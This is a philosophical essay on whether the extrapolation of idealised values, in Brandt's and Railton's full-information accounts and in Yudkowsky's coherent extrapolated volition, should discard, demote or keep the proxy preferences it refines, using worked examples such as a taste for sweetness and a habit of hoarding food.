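# Should the extrapolation of idealised values discard or keep the proxy preferences it refines?

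## What it means to discard or keep a proxy preference

Extrapolation, which philosophers also call idealisation, is the attempt to work out what a person would value if she had fuller information, reasoned more clearly and had settled the conflicts among her own wants. Moral philosophers use it to say what is good for someone. Peter Railton, in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, identifies a person's good with what he would want himself to want if he saw his situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Such theories are called full-information accounts. The same idea appears as a design goal in work on artificial intelligence. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, an AI would act on whatever humanity's wishes would converge on if people knew more and had grown up farther together.

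Extrapolation has to start from what people want now, and many of those wants began as stand-ins for something else. A student takes up running to lose weight, and after a year cares about running for its own sake. A proxy preference is one that arose because its object usually accompanied or led to something else, which is the preference's target. Extrapolation refines proxy preferences towards their targets. It is hard to decide what to do with a proxy preference once this refinement is under way, because by then it may be one of the things the person cares about most.

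### Means, ends and stand-ins

Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* distinguishes between wanting something as a means and wanting it as an end. An instrumental value is something a person wants only because of what she expects it to bring about, while a terminal value is something she wants for its own sake. For example, a man wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he came to think it would kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her. His wish for her to live does not depend on any such expectation.

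Decision theory represents these two kinds of value differently. The decision-maker has a set of actions, a set of outcomes, a utility function U that gives each outcome a number, and a probability P for each outcome after each action. The expected utility of an action a is the sum of P(o given a) × U(o) over all outcomes o. Let the sister's survival have utility 1 and her death utility 0, and let penicillin raise her chance of survival from 0.3 to 0.9. Giving the drug then has an expected utility of 0.9, and withholding it 0.3. U depends only on whether she survives, so the drug's value comes entirely from the probabilities, and a change of belief about the drug can remove it. Yudkowsky concludes that instrumental value is a convenience in planning, to be discarded wherever the means no longer leads to the end. For example, someone about to drive to the supermarket for chocolate puts the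 car keys away on hearing that the chocolate is gone.

Extrapolation would be easy for an agent built like this, because correcting its probabilities and leaving its utilities alone would remove every outdated means. People are harder to extrapolate. English uses "want" for both the penicillin and the sister's life, and *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* suggests that the brain may not mark the difference any more clearly. Someone who supports a gun ban in order to reduce crime may think of reducing crime as an end until she notices that she cares about crime because it kills people. People probably do not even store the history of how they came to have their values, so they must recover it through what the essay calls "error-prone projects of cognitive archaeology".

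Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, explains that people easily confuse a means with an end when the two reliably occur together, because both then lead to the same choices. He uses a thought experiment to separate the two. To find out whether someone values biodiversity for its own sake, he asks them to imagine a rare species of rodent that makes no difference to anything else they care about, and to consider whether its loss would still matter. This is a good test of what a person values today, but it doesn't settle what extrapolation should do with the answer. If someone does care about the rodent, one can still ask whether that concern is a legitimate end or a habit left over from a time when every species they had heard of was useful.

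Philosophers tend to say "final value" where writers on AI say "terminal value". Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, discuss whether final value differs from intrinsic value, which a thing has through its internal properties alone. If they do differ, a widow can value her wedding ring for its own sake because of its history, even though a copy would have the same internal properties. The fact that a proxy came to be valued because of something else would then not prove that it matters only as a means.

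Human values have no single written source that a procedure could consult. It has to work from choices, feelings, habits and professed principles, and decide which of these are data about a person's values, which are ends and which are mistakes. Much research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, makes that decision implicitly. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The sample grew out of four much-cited papers, most of them about training on human feedback, so it leans towards methods that collect preferences. The annotators agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values, but about 85% of the time on whether it substituted preferences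 for values, which is the finding that matters for proxies. A method that takes preferences as they stand gives every proxy among them full weight by default.

### Four treatments and three foods

An extrapolation can do four things with a proxy preference. It can discard the preference, giving it no weight in the refined values. It can demote the preference, keeping it only as a means to its target. It can keep the preference as an end, with weight of its own even where it diverges from the target. Or it can keep the preference as evidence, using it to find out what the target is and giving it no weight after that.

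An invented example shows how discarding a proxy preference differs from keeping it. Suppose that a liking for sweetness (S) evolved because sweetness signalled calories (E), and that each food is scored on both. Fruit has S = 6 and E = 6. A dessert made with artificial sweetener has S = 9 and E = 0. A tasteless paste has S = 0 and E = 9.

| Treatment of the taste for sweetness | Score used | Fruit | Dessert | Paste | Choice |
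|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the taste as it stands) | S | 6 | 9 | 0 | Dessert |
| Discard | E | 6 | 0 | 9 | Paste |
| Demote | E, with S as a route to it | 6 | 0 | 9 | Paste |
| Keep as an end, with equal weight | Average of S and E | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Fruit |
| Keep as evidence, E unknown | S as an estimate of E | 6 | 9 | 0 | Dessert |
| Keep as evidence, E known | E | 6 | 0 | 9 | Paste |

The biology behind the example is roughly right. *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis*, a review of research on sweeteners, states that humans evolved a preference for sweetness because it signalled energy-rich food, and that calorie-free sweeteners break this connection. *Determinants of Sweetness Preference*, a review of human studies, more cautiously calls the evolutionary account a hypothesis. The paste has a real counterpart in starch, which according to Ramirez (1990) is as important a source of carbohydrate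 calories as sugar but has no taste for humans. He adds that sweetness is not an accurate measure of the energy in a food. Sweetness was therefore only a rough sign of energy long before anyone manufactured sweeteners.

Discarding and demoting produce the same row of numbers, and an eater who could work out the calories in any food without effort would never notice a difference between them. The difference matters to real eaters because calculating takes them effort. In an orchard where the sweeter fruit always has more calories, someone who has demoted her taste for sweetness can still pick by it instead of calculating, and she stops relying on it when she comes to the dessert. Someone who has discarded the taste must look up the calories in every plum.

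Keeping sweetness as an end requires giving it a weight, and that weight affects which food the eater chooses. If w is the weight on S and 1 − w the weight on E, the fruit scores 6 whatever w is, the dessert scores 9w and the paste scores 9(1 − w). The fruit therefore wins only when w is between one third and two thirds. An eater who gives sweetness a weight of one fifth keeps it as an end but still eats the paste, as she would if she had discarded the taste. A choice between two pastes with E = 9, one of them faintly sweet, would distinguish these cases, provided the sweetness has no further effects. She will take the sweet one if sweetness is an end for her, but will have no reason to prefer either if she has discarded or demoted it.

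Keeping a proxy as an end is also most open to criticism here, because neither scale determines the weight w. Somebody has to choose it, and a critic can fairly ask where it came from. Discarding the proxy sets w to zero, which needs a defence as much as setting it to one half does.

The eater can keep her preference for sweetness as evidence without knowing its target, but to demote it she must already know that the target is calories. If nobody has told her so, her taste may be her only record of the target, and discarding it would leave her with nothing to choose by. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a paper on robots and other artificial agents, formalises the idea of keeping a proxy as evidence. A designer writes a proxy reward function, the formula by which the robot is to score what it achieves. The robot knows which environment she had in mind when she wrote it, and uses the formula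 as evidence to infer a probability distribution over the true reward functions she might have been trying to express. If those functions give a situation widely different scores, the robot can plan to avoid it.

Sweetness was a fair guide among fruit and honey, but the dessert comes from a different environment. An eater who reasoned like the robot would see that her estimate of 9 for the dessert rests on a link formed under other conditions, and she would probably settle for the fruit until someone measured E. An eater would take the dessert only if she trusted the old link under all conditions.

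It would be unwise to count on proxy preferences to fade when their links to what they track break. Sweetness might lose its appeal after enough desserts without the usual energy, and then nobody would have to choose a treatment. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* considers whether repeated exposure to sweetness without that energy modifies learned food preferences. The review describes the hypothesis as biologically plausible, but most of its support comes from experimental and animal data, and the evidence in humans is limited.

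### Who sets the target

The table rests on the assumption that the purpose of sweetness is to provide calories. An eater could reasonably ask whose purpose that is, since it may not be hers.

One answer is that the process which produced the preference sets its target. This answer is attractive because it rests on a matter of fact that biologists can investigate. But evolution did not literally want calories; ancestors who liked sweet food left more descendants. The chain also continues past calories. Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* traces how sugary food in autumn becomes stored fat, which carries the animal through the winter so that it can mate in spring and have offspring in summer. At every step, natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on, directly or through its relatives. By that standard E is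 itself a proxy. Anyone who discards the dessert because it does not serve the purpose of the process should, to be consistent, also discard sex with birth control and recordings of Bach. Yudkowsky thinks humans are better off without the single goal, and few readers will feel that learning some biology has shown their love of music to be a mistake.

Calories are a poor target even for someone who accepts a loose form of the evolutionary standard. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* points out that sugar and fat were the scarcest and most critical foods fifty thousand years ago, whereas in rich countries today calories are abundant and actively harmful. The tastes that evolution produces can also be hard to predict from the process itself. *And it was surprisingly good* retells Yudkowsky's argument that aliens who had studied human evolution closely might predict a craving for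 something fatty, sweet and salty, such as bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but would not predict ice cream. If that is right, the history of a preference doesn't fully determine even what the preference is for, and is unlikely to determine what it ought to become.

Another answer leaves the matter to the eater's reflective endorsement, meaning what she would stand by after thinking it through under good conditions. The general theory behind this answer is idealising subjectivism, which holds that something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, she would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it after some idealisation procedure. The word "because" makes this stronger than the claim that a well-informed person is good at detecting value, since it means that her idealised attitudes make the thing valuable relative to her.

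Reflection can lead the eater to any of the three foods. If she took the dessert to fuel a long walk and is glad to learn that it contains no energy, she was mistaken about means and should have the paste. She may instead find that she wants both pleasure and nourishment, and take the fruit. Or she may learn the whole history of taste receptors, say that she never cared about calories, and choose more dessert. In that last case sweetness is a proxy only in its origin. She doesn't value it as a stand-in for anything else, so an extrapolation that corrected it towards E would replace her values with somebody else's. The weak point of this answer is the procedure, since critics doubt that any one way of idealising a person has a better claim than its rivals to represent her values.

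The remaining answer is that the target is a good independent of both the process and the person. This fits well with the good-based theories of desire described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009). On these theories, to want something is to believe that it is good or, in the version that Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie each developed, for it to appear good. A desire is then something like a perception, and can be mistaken in the same way. If goodness is also independent of the wanter, the eater's craving has a target whether or not she ever aimed at it or evolution selected for it, and refining the craving means perceiving that good more accurately.

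The encyclopedia raises a puzzle for these theories: rats seem to want to get away from cats, yet it is hard to believe that rats represent anything as good. If rats can want things without representing them as good, people may be able to as well. The rival theories define desire as a disposition to act, as a disposition to feel pleasure, or as a use of mental representations to drive reward-based learning. None of these definitions includes a standard of goodness that a desire could fail to meet. Someone who accepts one of them and still wants to criticise the taste for sweetness needs a standard from outside the theory.

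Much of the disagreement in the cases that follow comes from this choice of target, even where it appears to be about how to treat the proxy. Two people can agree that extrapolation should remove proxies and still disagree about which preferences to remove. Someone who takes nourishment as the target would remove the love of sweetness, while someone who takes enjoyment as the target would see sweetness as close to the target and might instead remove the anxious habit of counting calories.

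## Brandt and Railton on correcting desires with full information

Philosophers who base a person's good on her desires have an obvious reason to correct those desires first. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. The marriage would make her unhappy. But these philosophers also don't want to judge her desires by a standard that has nothing to do with her. Loeb observes in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) that it is appealing to think a person's good depends on something in herself, since otherwise she might ask why she should take an interest in it.

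Full information seems to let us criticise a person's desires using only facts and her own reactions to them. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton both used this approach, but Brandt put the informed self in the actual person's place, while Railton made her an adviser to that person. A proxy preference can fare quite differently under the two accounts.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt set out the most explicit procedure for discarding desires in his book *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called it cognitive psychotherapy, though a person can do it without a therapist. She repeatedly brings to mind all the available information relevant to a desire, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. The reflection must be free of values, so she may use facts and logic, but nobody may scold her, reward her or tell her what decent people want. Whatever its object, a desire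 that would survive this process is rational in Brandt's sense, one that would die out is irrational, and one that would only weaken is irrational to that extent.

Brandt drew on the psychology of learning to argue that facts could change what people want for its own sake. People come to like many things because those things once accompanied something else they liked, and the liking can fade when they notice often enough that the two no longer go together. He described four ways in which such learning goes wrong, illustrated here with invented examples. A desire may depend on a false belief, as when a student sets her heart on medicine because she wrongly thinks her father always hoped for it. A culture may arouse a desire artificially, by teaching children to admire a job before they know what the work is like. A person may generalise from an untypical case, as when a man avoids all dogs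 because one bit him. Finally, early deprivation may have exaggerated a desire.

To illustrate early deprivation, suppose that Ines often went hungry as a child. Full shelves meant there would be supper, and she came to love the sight of them. At forty she is well paid and lives above a supermarket, but she keeps ninety days of food in her flat and feels wretched when the stock runs down. She first wanted full shelves as a proxy for not going hungry, and she now wants them for their own sake.

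To follow Brandt's procedure, she first collects the relevant facts: her income, the shop's opening hours, how much food she throws away, and how her attachment began. For weeks, she pictures these as concretely as she can each time she is about to buy another crate of tins. Suppose the urge shrinks until she is content with ten days' food. Brandt would count her desire for the other eighty days' worth as irrational. Her love of a ten-day stock has survived, so she keeps it as an end. She may also store some rice in case of snow, but that is an ordinary means, and the procedure does not change it.

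Brandt recognised that the same treatment might work on almost anything a person has learned to love. If a desire were irrational whenever it could conceivably fade in this way, he wrote, the irrational ones would include a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother and even the desire for one's own happiness. He therefore counted a desire as irrational only so far as the procedure would actually diminish it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* denies that this is a distinction, because "would actually" still describes something that has not happened. That seems too quick. A wine glass dropped on stone could conceivably survive, but it would break. Similarly, one can say that a woman's love for her mother could conceivably fade under reflection but would not.

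Brandt's answer is also weak because it makes the survival of a desire depend on how deeply ingrained it is. On his account, a fondness for carols could be irrational because it is weak enough to wear away, while a cruel man's pleasure in humiliating waiters could be rational because it survives his learning every fact about how they feel.

The carols example gives a good reason to keep some proxies. A student who learns that her father never cared about medicine corrects a false belief, but someone who loses her love of carols by reminding herself for the hundredth time that no presents will follow learns nothing new. An extrapolation could discard the student's ambition and keep the love of carols, but it would have to distinguish between showing that a desire rests on a false belief and wearing the desire down by repetition, which Brandt's test doesn't do. The cruel man is a problem for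 anyone who relies on facts alone to correct desires, whatever they think about proxies.

Velleman (1988) objects to the instruction to represent the facts vividly, because the same facts can be represented vividly in many ways. Ines can picture the vegetables that rotted last month or the bare cupboard of her childhood. Both pictures are accurate and relevant, but the vegetables would probably weaken her desire, while the cupboard might well strengthen it. Even if she has to use every accurate picture, the facts about her shelves don't determine in what order or how often. There may therefore be no single answer to whether her desire would survive, so the procedure supports neither keeping nor discarding it until someone has chosen the pictures.

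### Railton's adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves milk, partly because it is familiar and partly to settle his stomach. Lonnie is dehydrated, which travellers often can't detect by introspection, and milk would make him worse because it is hard to digest. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a counterpart who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and who reasons faultlessly from ends to means. Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's actual condition, whatever he would like to drink now.

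Railton had a good reason for asking the informed self for advice, since a fully informed person wants no more information for himself but may well want his ignorant counterpart to look for some. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives another case, in which a labourer's informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. The informed self's wish to tackle a hard problem is little evidence of what would be good for the labourer.

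Lonnie's milk is an easy case because his craving rests largely on a mistake about means. Advice makes more difference when a proxy has become an end. For Railton, the advice depends partly on Lonnie's existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones. An adviser to Ines would have to consider the same things about her. Ines-Plus may not want full shelves herself, but she knows that the tins cost little and that Ines would sleep badly for a year without them, so she might advise Ines to keep thirty days' food.

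If Ines-Plus's only reason is Ines's sleep, she now values full shelves only as a means to rest. Railton's account also allows her to keep them as an end, since he counts something as intrinsically good for a person when it is in her interest without reference to any other interest of hers. Ines-Plus would then want Ines to want full shelves even if Ines slept soundly without them. Full information neither requires this attitude nor rules it out.

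Later in the story, Lonnie develops a proxy preference that does him good. He drinks the milk and feels worse, then sees a sign for 7-Up, a familiar soft drink, buys a bottle and recovers without knowing why. After several such trips, he has a settled desire for clear drinks when he is ill. Railton uses the episode to illustrate how trial and error can bring people's wants closer to their interests. The new desire is a proxy for rehydration, and since Lonnie may never learn that, there is a strong case for keeping it, at least as evidence. Railton warns that trial and error is unreliable, because people can live a normal life without recognising some of their most basic interests, and cultures can instil wants that conflict with those interests.

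An adviser also needs a standard for turning knowledge into advice, and Shemmer argues that Railton does not supply one. What one person wants for another need not be for the other's good. John, for example, may want his neighbour to clean their common path only for John's benefit. If an informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, we would conclude that he was perverse rather than that hard work was good for his actual self. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent doesn't help, because benevolence means wanting a person's good, which is what the account is supposed to define.

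Shemmer proposes that an adviser must at least be able to justify the advice, in principle, to someone the actual person has reason to trust. He imagines an informed self who converts to a religion when the information permits this but doesn't require it. The actual person may find it unreasonable to do the same, which limits what the informed self can justifiably want for him. By the same reasoning, if the facts permit Ines either to go on loving full shelves or to stop, Ines-Plus cannot tell her to stop merely because Ines-Plus has stopped. This is a better defence of proxies than anything in Brandt, although it covers only those that the facts leave open. Shemmer thinks the resulting account departs from ordinary intuitions about well-being.

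### Whether one adviser can know every life

Rosati (1995) doubts that an informed adviser would have authority over the person she advises. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, gives the example of a woman who makes her friends uncomfortable by freely pointing out their faults. The adviser has to empathise with the friends to understand their discomfort fully. If the woman has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may not matter to her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self recommends it.

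Norlin thinks it is an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what such an adviser wanted for them. Rosati complains that full-information accounts identify a person with her present motives and so cannot handle questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies more directly, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, that a person's ideals are among her motives. The blunt woman may already wish that she were kinder, in which case the adviser's wishes connect with something she cares about. Where there is no such wish, Rosati's objection would let Ines keep her shelves, but it would equally let the woman keep her bluntness, because it favours whatever a person now cares about, proxy or not.

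Rosati also argues that no adviser could have all the knowledge the job requires, and Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also concludes that the approach is unworkable. Some knowledge about a life, above all what it is like to live it, seems available only to someone who lives it. Suppose an adviser has to compare the life of a nun who never leaves her valley with that of a war correspondent. The essayist Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, describes the two ways Sobel considers for an adviser to gain the necessary experience.

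The adviser could live the lives one after another and remember them all, but a nun who remembers the war is not living the life of a nun who never left the valley. If the adviser instead forgets each life before starting the next, her verdicts from within them may conflict, with no obvious standpoint from which to decide between them. Rosati adds that anyone able to appreciate both lives fully would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own with which to prefer one.

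Most of the replies lower the standard for the adviser. Gwern rejects the premise that she must never make a mistake, because no moral theory could satisfy it. Stephen Campbell, in a thesis that Gwern summarises, argues that a ranking of lives, like a person's ranking of ice-cream flavours, can be accurate without being perfectly precise. Anton Tupa suggests that an adviser could judge a life from knowledge about it without taking up its point of view. Norlin points out that the objections apply only to accounts that require knowledge of everything about a person's options, and thinks Rosati might accept one that required only what the person is capable of knowing. These replies are sensible, but if the adviser knows only some of the possible lives, someone has to choose which ones. Ines-Plus's advice about the shelves might depend on whether those lives include a contented minimalist's.

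Sobel makes another point that bears more directly on proxies. In a passage Murphy quotes, he argues that the limitations full information removes are fundamental to shaping people's capacity to value things as they do. Someone may love the town she grew up in partly because she did not grow up in all the others. If she could remember a childhood in every town, her love for this one might fade even though she had learned nothing bad about it. Anyone who discarded her original preference for that reason would be treating a change in her as a discovery about the town.

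Railton similarly concedes in a footnote that giving a person full information may disturb the interests one is trying to measure. There is a real case for keeping the proxy for attachments of this kind, but it rests on a guess about fully informed people, whom no one has been able to observe.

### Nothing to hold fixed

Many of these difficulties would be milder if one could hold a person's values fixed while her knowledge grew. This is possible for some imaginable agents, such as a robot whose programmers write "maximise paperclips" into one place in its code, its utility function slot. They can then make the robot far more intelligent and reread the slot to confirm that its values have not changed.

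Humans have no such slot, only a tangle of wants, beliefs and habits. For an idealising subjectivist, the procedure turns these into definite values, so there are no earlier definite values to check its output against. This makes discarding riskier, because there is no record that Ines really valued avoiding hunger and that the shelves were only a stand-in. But there is also no record that the shelves are one of her real values.

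Idealisation may seem less controversial than it is because people tend to think first of mistakes about means. In one example from the debate over idealising subjectivism, Alfred takes his puppy to the park to make it happy, unaware that it is a simple robot without consciousness. Correcting his belief helps him get what he already wants. In a contrasting example, Betty feels passionately about a cause, but would reject her feelings if she knew they came from a desire to impress her friend Beatrice.

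If Betty now cares about the cause for its own sake, the discovery contradicts nothing she believes about the cause and shows her no better way of getting anything else she wants. When she rejects the cause, she gives up an end because of where it came from. She is free to do that, but she needs a further premise, such as that ends acquired in order to impress people do not count. The facts alone don't supply that premise, and another woman could learn the same thing about herself and keep campaigning. Evolutionary debunking, which dismisses values because natural selection explains them, needs the same kind of premise. Whoever wants to discard the proxy therefore has to argue for doing so, and this is the strongest reason so far for keeping proxies as ends.

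Full information is also much stranger than the Lonnie-Plus example suggests. In a thought experiment from the same debate, an ordinary man, Joe, meets "galaxy Joe", a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, running computations that he cannot explain. He says the computations are a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. Joe would prefer a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a dreadful mistake.

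By hypothesis, Joe would agree if he were enlarged in the same way, but it isn't clear that this gives him a reason to defer now. Few people deciding whether to put down a sick dog would consult a galaxy-sized mind grown from the dog, and it is hard to say why humans should be different. Joe can at least see the appeal of puppies for himself. But the same reasoning would favour any present preference over any he cannot yet understand, and a child of six could use it to reject most of what she will love at forty. Joe has grounds for distrusting an adviser so different from him, but he could still listen to a version of himself who had only read and travelled more.

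Different routes to full information may also leave a person with different desires. Railton hoped that a person's informed desires would be definite enough for his purposes, but he said that one way of showing this depended on a "big 'if'", that the order in which she learned things made no difference in the end. Suppose that a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether her idealised self reads it, and the fact that she would approve afterwards doesn't settle the question.

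Still, many procedures may agree on particular questions even if none is uniquely correct. For example, hardly any plausible procedure would leave a person wanting to eat bricks. If every reasonable way of informing Ines led her to give up most of her tins, the lack of a single correct procedure would be a poor reason to keep them.

Where the procedures disagree, a person could choose among them by her present standards. She may want her values to be consistent, for instance, but find that consistency requires giving up something she loves. Her wish for consistency is a want, as is her attachment, and it does not automatically take priority because it is about other wants. Letting her idealised self choose would be circular, because a thorough enough brainwashing would also leave her approving of it. She can instead treat the loss of the attachment as a reason to doubt the procedure and revise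 it, which gives the proxy an influence it never had in Brandt's method. She may also consider the attachment and the inconsistency together and decide to give up the attachment.

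## Coherent extrapolated volition and the values evolution left us

Brandt and Railton each tried to say what is good for one person, whereas Yudkowsky meant CEV to guide an AI powerful enough to remake the world. If such an AI wrongly discarded or kept a proxy preference, everyone could lose something, and the mistake might be impossible to undo.

### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. Giving him box A because he asked for it would not really help him.

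Fred's wish for box A rests on a mistake about means, as Lonnie's craving for milk largely did. Extrapolation is harder when Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and asks what he would want the code of a benevolent AI to look like. Fred would need years of schooling and would have to answer moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask, which might change him so much that today's Fred wouldn't recognise him.

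Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how far an extrapolation has strayed or broken down. Spread is unpredictability, as when the most anyone can say about Fred is that he has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want a banana if he got one but would complain indignantly if he didn't. Distance is the difficulty of explaining the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. It is short if he would readily agree once he heard the explanation, medium if he would need long education and argument first, and long if the wish would be incomprehensible to him.

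Fred gives up box A at short distance, but Ines might give up her ninety days of tins only at medium distance, if at all. Yudkowsky thinks friends should not extrapolate each other that far. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision, because people extrapolate one another badly and are too ready to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. Yudkowsky lets a CEV extrapolate further, so the AI might still override a proxy that Ines's friends ought to respect.

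### What the formula removes and what it keeps

CEV is what humanity would wish for under four conditions, so far as those wishes agree. The first two conditions, that people "knew more" and "thought faster", mostly correct their choice of means. Fred would choose box B if he knew more. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would still want the banana if he thought faster, but he would see without another week's thought that three ropes and a teddy bear are enough.

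The third condition, that people were "more the people we wished we were", can remove ends as well. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. His real motive is that he hates Steve, and the stated reason is a rationalisation. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred diminished as he hopes, he would be horrified at what he had wanted. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, and notes that this is a medium-distance extrapolation.

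This works even if Fred is right about Steve, because another of Fred's own wants, about the kind of person he is, overrides his wish to kill. Yudkowsky's third condition could apply even to the cruel man whose pleasure in humiliating waiters survived Brandt's procedure, but only if he has some wish to be kinder. Yudkowsky admits that many people may have no such wish. He imagines a case in which only a fifth of humanity cares about niceness, and concedes that the rest might then choose rules that fifth would detest. He still declines to build compassion into the procedure, because it is people who judge compassion to be better than hatred, and he wants the extrapolation to find that judgement in them.

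The fourth condition, that people "had grown up farther together", accounts for their influence on one another. Someone extrapolated alone in a padded cell would miss the social forces that help make people kind. The AI then acts where the resulting wishes cohere. Coherence depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Humanity probably has no coherent wish about Ines's shelves, in which case the AI would have no reason to touch them.

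Yudkowsky wants to protect almost everything that people would not repudiate. He ridicules plans to give an AI a short list of moral principles. He pictures human psychology as a utility function with hundreds of components, and argues that an AI given rough copies of the first ten would totally disregard the rest. It might, for example, keep people from harm by taking away their liberty. His own list of what he values in humanity includes love and fairness but also naughtiness and juvenile mischief, which few people would think to put in a moral code.

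A drive stays in the extrapolation as an end in itself unless it rests on a mistake or the person would, on reflection, rather not have it. The drive's origin is relevant only if the person cares where it came from.

### Love and boredom

In later essays such as *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky treats the many drives that natural selection left behind as terminal values for the people who have them. *Value is Fragile* (2009) adds that losing even one of them could ruin the future. For example, a mind with nearly all human values but no sense of boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time.

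Boredom illustrates the difference between demoting a proxy to a means and keeping it as an end. Suppose boredom evolved because it drove our ancestors to look for better food and shelter. An AI that treated boredom only as a means of finding better things would have no use for it after finding the best thing. It would then start replaying that thing, and by its own standards it would be right. It would have a reason to stop only if it also gave variety some weight for its own sake.

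Yudkowsky's *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* applies the same history to love, in the form of a dialogue. One speaker marvels that a process as cruel as natural selection produced creatures who love, and the other explains how it could have happened. Mothers evolved to love their children because the children share their genes. But mothers love their children for who they are, not for their genes, and some mothers adopt. Friendship began in exchanges of favours, yet people can tell a true friend from a fair-weather one, and someone with many true friends is more formidable than someone with many allies of convenience. A capacity for real devotion could therefore spread even though people sometimes die because of it.

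In Yudkowsky's phrase, the single standard of fitness "shattered into a thousand values", and people who have those values are right to care about them. He denies that explaining a value's origin discredits it. Humans may like flowers because healthy flowers were a sign of fertile land, and he says knowing this does not lessen his joy in them. Like many such explanations, this one is a conjecture, but his argument depends only on the claim that some unloving process produced love, which is hard to deny for anyone who accepts evolution.

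Evolution also produced hatred, as the explaining speaker points out, so the fact that they evolved can't be what makes love worth keeping or hatred worth losing. One reader asked whether the essay on love would defend religious worship equally well if "spirituality" replaced "love" throughout. It would, if it were an argument for passing on whatever evolution left us. Yudkowsky needs a way to choose among evolved values, and the essay doesn't contain one.

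CEV supplies it, and to that extent the earlier text and the later essays fit together well. A mother who learns that her love helped to spread her genes has no mistake to correct, because she never loved her daughter as a way of spreading genes. Her case differs from that of someone who learns that the diamond he wants is in the other box. Evolution's "purpose" would be a goal only for someone who adopted it.

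In *Why not become a pure reproductive consequentialist?*, a reader of Yudkowsky's essays considers taking reproduction as the goal. Such a person would donate to sperm banks, ignore sexual desire unless sex might produce children or the desire became a distraction, give up sugary food and follow moral intuitions only when they were useful. The reader calls the idea slightly silly and doesn't plan to live by it. Another commenter likes it better and intends to adopt all the strategies except those that are no fun, which rules out the sperm bank. This commenter still uses enjoyment, one of evolution's proxies for reproduction, to decide how far to pursue reproduction itself.

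The two parts of Yudkowsky's view are harder to reconcile when people want to be rid of something they need. *Value is Fragile* warns designers against leaving out a value by accident, whereas the third condition of CEV lets people remove one on purpose. Most people find boredom unpleasant. If enough of them wished never to feel it again, a CEV might remove something that Yudkowsky says in the essay we must not lose, depending on when in the procedure they were asked.

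### Telling values from errors

One objection to CEV is that it has to separate people's values from their errors and has no principled way to do it. The natural method is to trace each want back to whatever it serves, keep the terminal values at the end of the chain and discard the instrumental ones. But all human wants originally served reproduction, so this method would count everything we care about as instrumental and discard love and music along with the wish for box A.

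The usual reply is that our values are instrumental only from evolution's point of view, and evolution has no mind and so no point of view. A mother's love does not depend on any belief about genes in the way that Fred's wish for box A depends on his belief about the diamond. Besides, if the deepest cause of a want were its real purpose, we would have no reason to stop at evolution, which is itself a product of physics, and would have to conclude that people really want to increase entropy. A critic can answer that reproduction is special because it provides the feedback that shaped our behaviour. That gives biologists a good reason to study reproduction, but it doesn't make anyone want it.

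The reply answers the regress, but people don't consistently put their own wants ahead of what those wants evolved for. Phil Goetz, in *Only humans can have human values*, distinguishes organismal preferences, which are what the creature itself pursues, from evolutionary preferences, which are what the behaviour was good for. Couples who use birth control satisfy their organismal preferences and frustrate the evolutionary ones, and hardly anyone outside the Catholic tradition thinks they are making an error. By the same rule, Goetz argues, a taste for fat, sugar and salt is a true human value even where it ruins people's health, and our horror of snakes would be a value to preserve even if the world filled up with friendly mechanical ones. He also claims that men naturally enjoy violence, and asks on what principle we could call that an obsolete instinct while calling sex with a condom the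 enjoyment of a preference.

He concludes that our intuitions follow no rule. In his view, a person's preferences form a network that can settle into many stable arrangements, and each arrangement makes its own way of separating values from biases look obvious. He therefore considers extrapolating values into a new environment an ill-posed problem, and he thinks the only consistent way to produce something with human values is to produce more humans.

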